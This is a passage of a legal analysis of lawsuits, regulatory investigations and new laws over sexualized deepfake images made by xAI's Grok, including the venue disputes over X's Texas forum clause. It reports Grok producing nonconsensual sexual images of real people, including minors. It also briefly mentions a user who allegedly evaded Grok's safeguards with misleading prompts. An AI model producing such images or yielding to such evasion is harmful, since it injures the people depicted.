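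- In February 2026 Judge Noël Wise transferred another user's case in the Northern District of California's *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026). Trupia had called the clause unconscionable but did not explain why.

Several of these wins carry less weight than they seem to, because Trupia never responded to X's motion and the father in Connecticut had no lawyer. But Eliza Labs, like St. Clair, conceded seeing the terms, and it lost on the same ground. Carter's order was the expected result under current law.

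### Why xAI lost in California

Austin Skaggs, a California resident, sued xAI in May 2026 on behalf of Grok's American users. He says the company disclosed private queries, including ones about his health and finances, to third parties. Goldman notes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that xAI asked to move the case to Texas, and that both sides agreed it should go there if xAI's terms had formed a contract. On 13 August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that the terms had not formed a contract.

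*Skaggs* involved the terms for Grok's own website, and Freeman based her reasoning on the layout of two screens. The sign-up page had four buttons for different ways to join. Below them was a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and then a gray notice with white links at the very bottom. Freeman reasoned that a new user would see that the line for existing members did not apply to him and stop reading. On the chat page, the notice was again at the bottom, far below the box where users type. xAI told her that it was "directly beneath the query box," which she called "patently untrue."

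Freeman agreed with xAI that someone who opens an optional account and uses it repeatedly should expect terms, but that did not excuse hiding them. On 22 October the same federal court reached a similar conclusion in *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, a suit over paid Grok subscriptions, and refused to send the case to private arbitration.

xAI had cited St. Clair's transfer to Freeman as a reason to grant its motion. She distinguished it on the ground that St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms, according to PPC Land. This is the main difference between the two cases, and it would probably have been enough by itself. The law differs too. The federal appeals court for the western states has become stricter about online contracts, especially in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Goldman thinks Grok's sign-up page might just have passed before that decision and is clearly deficient after it.

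The other ruling came in *Doe v. X.AI*, whose facts are closer to those of St. Clair's case. It is a proposed class action over sexualized images made by Grok, separate from the one the Tennessee teenagers started. On 28 September, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had wanted the pause because of related criminal proceedings.

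Three of the four plaintiffs used X and say Grok posted altered pictures of them in early January. xAI argued that each of them had clicked "Got it" twice and kept using X through June, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which. They also objected to X changing its terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined X in March 2009, when the terms did not mention accepting future changes.

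Any of these points could have persuaded Pitts, as could the situation of the fourth plaintiff, who is not alleged to be an X user. She says someone used Grok to alter images of her as a minor, which never appeared on X. X's terms could hardly bind her, and sending the other three plaintiffs to Texas would have split the case. St. Clair sued alone and admitted seeing the terms. The rulings are therefore compatible. However, three other judges in Pitts's district had already enforced X's clause, and a different judge might have sent at least some of the *Doe* plaintiffs to Texas.

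Since these disputes began, X has added a clause to its terms that requires arbitration if the parties cannot use the Texas courts. The new terms, dated October 2026, also add a waiver of class actions and jury trials where the law permits one. A future plaintiff who defeats the Texas clause could therefore end up before a private arbitrator, which many would like even less than a Texas court. X still has to show that users accepted the new terms. In August 2026, a federal appeals court refused to enforce another company's arbitration clause because the company could change its terms at will without notice, but X announced its revision a month ahead.

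### The choice of Texas court

X is based in Bastrop, Texas, in the Western District, but its terms send federal cases to the Northern District. When X changed its terms to require this, Reuters noted that the Western District has far fewer Republican-appointed judges, according to the ABA Journal's *If you want to sue X, it has to be in Texas*. Republican presidents appointed 10 of the Northern District's 11 active judges, and the district assigns cases by the division where they are filed, Nolan reports. Most federal courts assign cases at random. A plaintiff who files in a Northern District division with few judges therefore has a good idea of who will hear the case.

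The "7" at the start of the Texas suit's docket number stands for Wichita Falls, a division where O'Connor has long heard most civil cases. His financial disclosure for 2023 showed between $15,000 and $50,000 of stock in Tesla, Musk's car company. Goldman told KQED that X was "doing a form of judge shopping." X has not explained why it filed there.

The criticism is fair but gives St. Clair little legal help. Companies may choose a convenient court in a contract, and many do. A suspicion that the judges there will be friendly is not one of the public interests that courts may still consider under *Atlantic Marine*. If she thinks O'Connor has a conflict, she can ask him to step aside, as he has in at least one case involving X, but he could well refuse because Tesla is a separate company from xAI.

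There is little evidence yet on how people with complaints like hers fare in that court. In February 2026 a judge threw out a proposed class action by an OnlyFans creator who had sued X after someone shared his photographs there, according to Law360's *Doe v. X Corp. et al*, which lists O'Connor as the judge. It appears to be a case that a California court had sent to Texas under X's clause. But the creator lost on the wording of a statute about intimate images, and St. Clair's product claims do not depend on that statute.

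The appeals court above O'Connor can also review his venue decisions. In August 2026 that court, the Fifth Circuit (2026), ordered him to reconsider his refusal to move X's suit against Media Matters to California. He had called Media Matters' request part of a "pattern" of gamesmanship, Texas Lawbook reports. A similar petition from St. Clair would be harder to win, because she would be asking to leave a court that her contract names.

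xAI relies on its terms against users who make images, too. In its July 2026 suit against the South Carolina man, filed in a Texas federal court, it alleges that he opened multiple accounts and entered misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards. The company wants unspecified damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok, according to Riverfront Times. Much of its argument rests on X's terms of service and acceptable use policy, as Techdirt observes in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. If the theory works, xAI could try to recover from users some of what their victims win from it. Few users could pay much of a large judgment, though, and a contract between xAI and the person who typed a request would not reduce what xAI owes the person in the picture.

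## What regulators and legislatures did

While St. Clair and xAI argued over where her case belonged, governments acted against the same images with powers no private plaintiff has. Three governments cut off access to Grok within days. Investigations have been slower, and no British or EU regulator appears to have fined anyone over the images by early December 2026. The statutes do little for St. Clair because they came too late, cover only more explicit images, or give victims no right to sue.

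### Blocking Grok

On 10 January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry acted under rules that require online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. Its regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices that month, and objected that the measures described in their replies depended mainly on users reporting bad images. The Philippines blocked the chatbot on 16 January under its laws on child pornography and cybercrime.

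None of the blocks lasted long. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced further safeguards. After X explained in a letter how it would prevent misuse, Indonesia restored access on 1 February but kept the option of blocking Grok again.

It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved. xAI's first restrictions, which seem to have caused most of the reduction in sexualized images on X, came before any of the blocks. Two blocks were in force when the company announced its wider ban on 14 January, but by then Britain and California had also opened investigations. All three governments lifted their blocks based on the company's assurances, around the time reporters were still getting sexual images from Grok's separate app.

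### Investigations in Britain, Europe and Canada

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. This is a weak defence in Britain, because X's duties concern how it runs its service and apply regardless of who made the picture.

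But Ofcom said in February that, because of the way the Act treats chatbots, it could not investigate images people made in the standalone Grok service, including the most explicit ones.

In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation on 14 October, nine months after opening it. Its public criticism of X that day concerned hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Britain's data protection regulator opened separate investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, and no decision has been reported in those either.

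The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under this law in December 2025 for other failings, including the design of its paid verification marks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that X has published three annual risk reports and that none of them mentions Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

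Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, it can find a violation without deciding whether any particular image was illegal, which could make its case fairly simple. X could reply that Grok belongs to a sister company, but X itself built Grok into the site. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle described the US administration as putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement.

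Ireland's data protection regulator oversees X because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. In February it began investigating whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data through Grok, built in data protection from the start, and properly assessed the privacy risks. xAI's privacy assessment did not examine the @Grok account separately, which may make the last point hard for the company to defend. The maximum fine under EU data protection law is 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

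French prosecutors have gone furthest in treating the matter as a crime. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, in an investigation that began with other complaints and now includes sexual deepfakes. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend, and they said they would continue without him. Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value (cited in Vergnolle). Any evidence for this suspicion would help St. Clair prove intent, the hardest part of her emotional distress claim.

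In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image tools had violated Canadian privacy law. He cannot fine companies under that law, and if a company rejects his recommendations, he may have to go to court.

### Letters and lawsuits from American states

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, hours before X announced its ban on revealing edits. He sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Baldocchi describes it as a demand that xAI remove explicit images of children and stop making them. The letter also covered adults who had not consented and relied partly on the California statute that Al-Khatahtbeh later used in her suit. Bonta gave the company five days to show what it was doing.

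On 23 January, attorneys general from 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. They described "immeasurable harm" to the victims and reminded the company that it must obey the law. Neither this letter nor California's has legal force of its own. Such letters mainly warn of a lawsuit and make it harder for a company to claim ignorance later. These two can't help St. Clair show that xAI had notice, because the images in her original complaint predate them. California does not appear to have sued since.

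The city of Baltimore brought a consumer protection suit in March, and Virginia and Oregon filed theirs on 23 November. The two states accuse Musk's companies of avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) adds that the companies promoted both X and Grok as safe. Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk Companies Over Grok AI's Sexualized Imagery* (2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation. The total will depend on what the court counts as one violation. Both states also want court orders to stop the practices. The companies' formal answers would not normally be due before mid-December.

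These states avoid several of St. Clair's problems. X's terms of service do not bind a state that is enforcing its own law, so xAI cannot use the forum selection clause to move these cases to Texas. xAI would also find it harder to remove them to federal court. The usual ground for removal is that the parties are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so xAI would need another ground. A state can also usually win a deceptive advertising case without proving that a particular person believed the advertisement and was harmed as a result. St. Clair's own deceptive practices claim looks weak on that point.

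Section 230 also applies to states, since it has no exception for attorneys general enforcing state law. But a claim that xAI misled the public about Grok's safety rests on xAI's own statements, and the company can hardly say that someone else provided them. The claim that xAI designed Grok carelessly will probably meet the same objections as St. Clair's.

### The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act

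The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, months before the scandal. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images online, including realistic images made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

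In early January St. Clair said that she was considering suing under this law. But as Baldocchi points out, it does not provide damages for victims. It also covers only nudity and sexually explicit material, so most bikini edits fall outside it. The more explicit images she alleges would probably qualify. If the removal duty had applied in January, X would have had two days to take those images down. She says that much of the material stayed up for more than seven days.

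The crime is awkward to apply to images posted by the @Grok account, because the user knew what he was asking for but xAI's account published the result, possibly without any employee knowing. Prosecutors would have an easier case against someone who made an image in the private app and posted it himself.

Since 2022, federal law has allowed people to sue over the disclosure of real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to digital forgeries. A victim could collect $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, but the House does not appear to have voted on it. The same thing happened to an earlier version in 2024. If the House has not voted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

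The bill allows suits against any "person," a word that normally includes companies in federal statutes, although Baldocchi describes the bill as aimed at "individuals who knowingly produce, distribute, solicit and receive" these images. xAI would have stronger defenses than arguing that the bill excludes companies. A plaintiff would have to prove that xAI acted "knowingly," which is difficult when software makes the picture in seconds, and Section 230 applies to federal civil claims too. The bill would be most useful against users whom a victim can identify. It would probably not help St. Clair, because courts presume that new liability does not apply to past conduct.

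### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Identifying the user is often impossible. Minnesota legislators heard testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. They also heard from three women whose trusted friend had used easily available software to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. In response, the legislators banned such software by a combined vote of 197 to 1.

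The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. Nudifying means realistically showing an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show. The law exempts software that requires real technical skill from the user, which presumably includes conventional photo editors. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each use, 200 times the amount Virginia is seeking per violation.

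St. Clair would have found this law much easier to use than product liability, since she would not have to prove that Grok is a product or that its design was unreasonable. The law uses the definition of intimate parts in Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the buttocks, inner thigh and breast, so many bikini edits could count. But it applies only to claims that arose on or after 1 August 2026, and only if one of the parties lives in Minnesota. It leaves Section 230 unchanged.

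xAI sued on 27 July, in what Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology*, describe as a possible test of how far states can regulate AI. The law's breadth is the company's best argument. Its complaint calls the ban "vastly overinclusive," according to MLex's *xAI sues Minnesota over state law barring deepfake nude images* (2026). One of its examples, which News From The States reports, is an AI picture that President Trump posted of himself and members of his cabinet in bathing suits. The men are bare-chested, and a man's chest might count as a breast. The law has no exception for people who consent, either.

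xAI argues that the ban is content-based, meaning that it singles out images for what they show. Courts usually strike down such laws unless they are narrowly written to serve a compelling interest. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an early version of the bill but has turned against the final one, saying that it fails to balance free speech with remedies for victims. Techdirt adds that the state's own supreme court had shown legislators how to write a law that would survive. In 2020 that court upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent.

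The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that an image generator is a tool, and that supplying a tool is not speech. Borrowing a comparison from an earlier case, it says that selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores is not the same as reading the books. It also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who want to make these images, because xAI says it bans such images. The office adds that because xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

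The lock pick comparison is strained, because nobody can tell whether an image generator breaks this law without looking at the pictures it makes. The last argument is much stronger. Minnesota can clearly forbid tools from making sexual images of children, and probably most nonconsensual nudes of adults. Such images are much more common than satirical pictures of the cabinet. The legislature could remove much of xAI's case by adding a consent exception and a narrower definition.

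No court has ruled on these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He wrote that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have moved faster (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). AI Challenge Watch notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

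xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may think that xAI has a serious free speech argument, or they may simply not want penalties of $500,000 to pile up while they decide. News reports describe the whole law as paused, although xAI had asked Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI.

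The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect in early December, and xAI cannot challenge it under the First Amendment.

### What public action and a private suit can each achieve

Governments can change what Grok does for everyone, sometimes quickly, and can demand information before they have proved anything. Much of what the public knows about how xAI ran the @Grok account comes from the Canadian investigation, while St. Clair has spent almost eleven months arguing mainly about where to sue. She may be able to use some of the investigation's findings as evidence, because American courts often admit factual findings from official investigations.

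But none of these governments will compensate St. Clair. Fines usually go to the treasury, and Minnesota's would fund grants to organizations that help crime victims. No regulator is known to be examining her claim that X cut off her income in retaliation, but a court could order xAI to compensate her for that if she proves it. Only St. Clair can decide to drop her own suit, while governments have other interests that could affect how they handle their cases. The European Commission could settle for less under American pressure, and a newly elected attorney general could drop a predecessor's suit.

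Her suit could also lead a court to decide whether a company that makes such an image is liable to the person in it under ordinary tort law, a question Ofcom and the Commission can largely avoid. If an appeals court found that it is, victims in many states could sue without waiting for new state laws. If the court found that it isn't, they would need laws like Minnesota's, which would have to survive First Amendment challenges.
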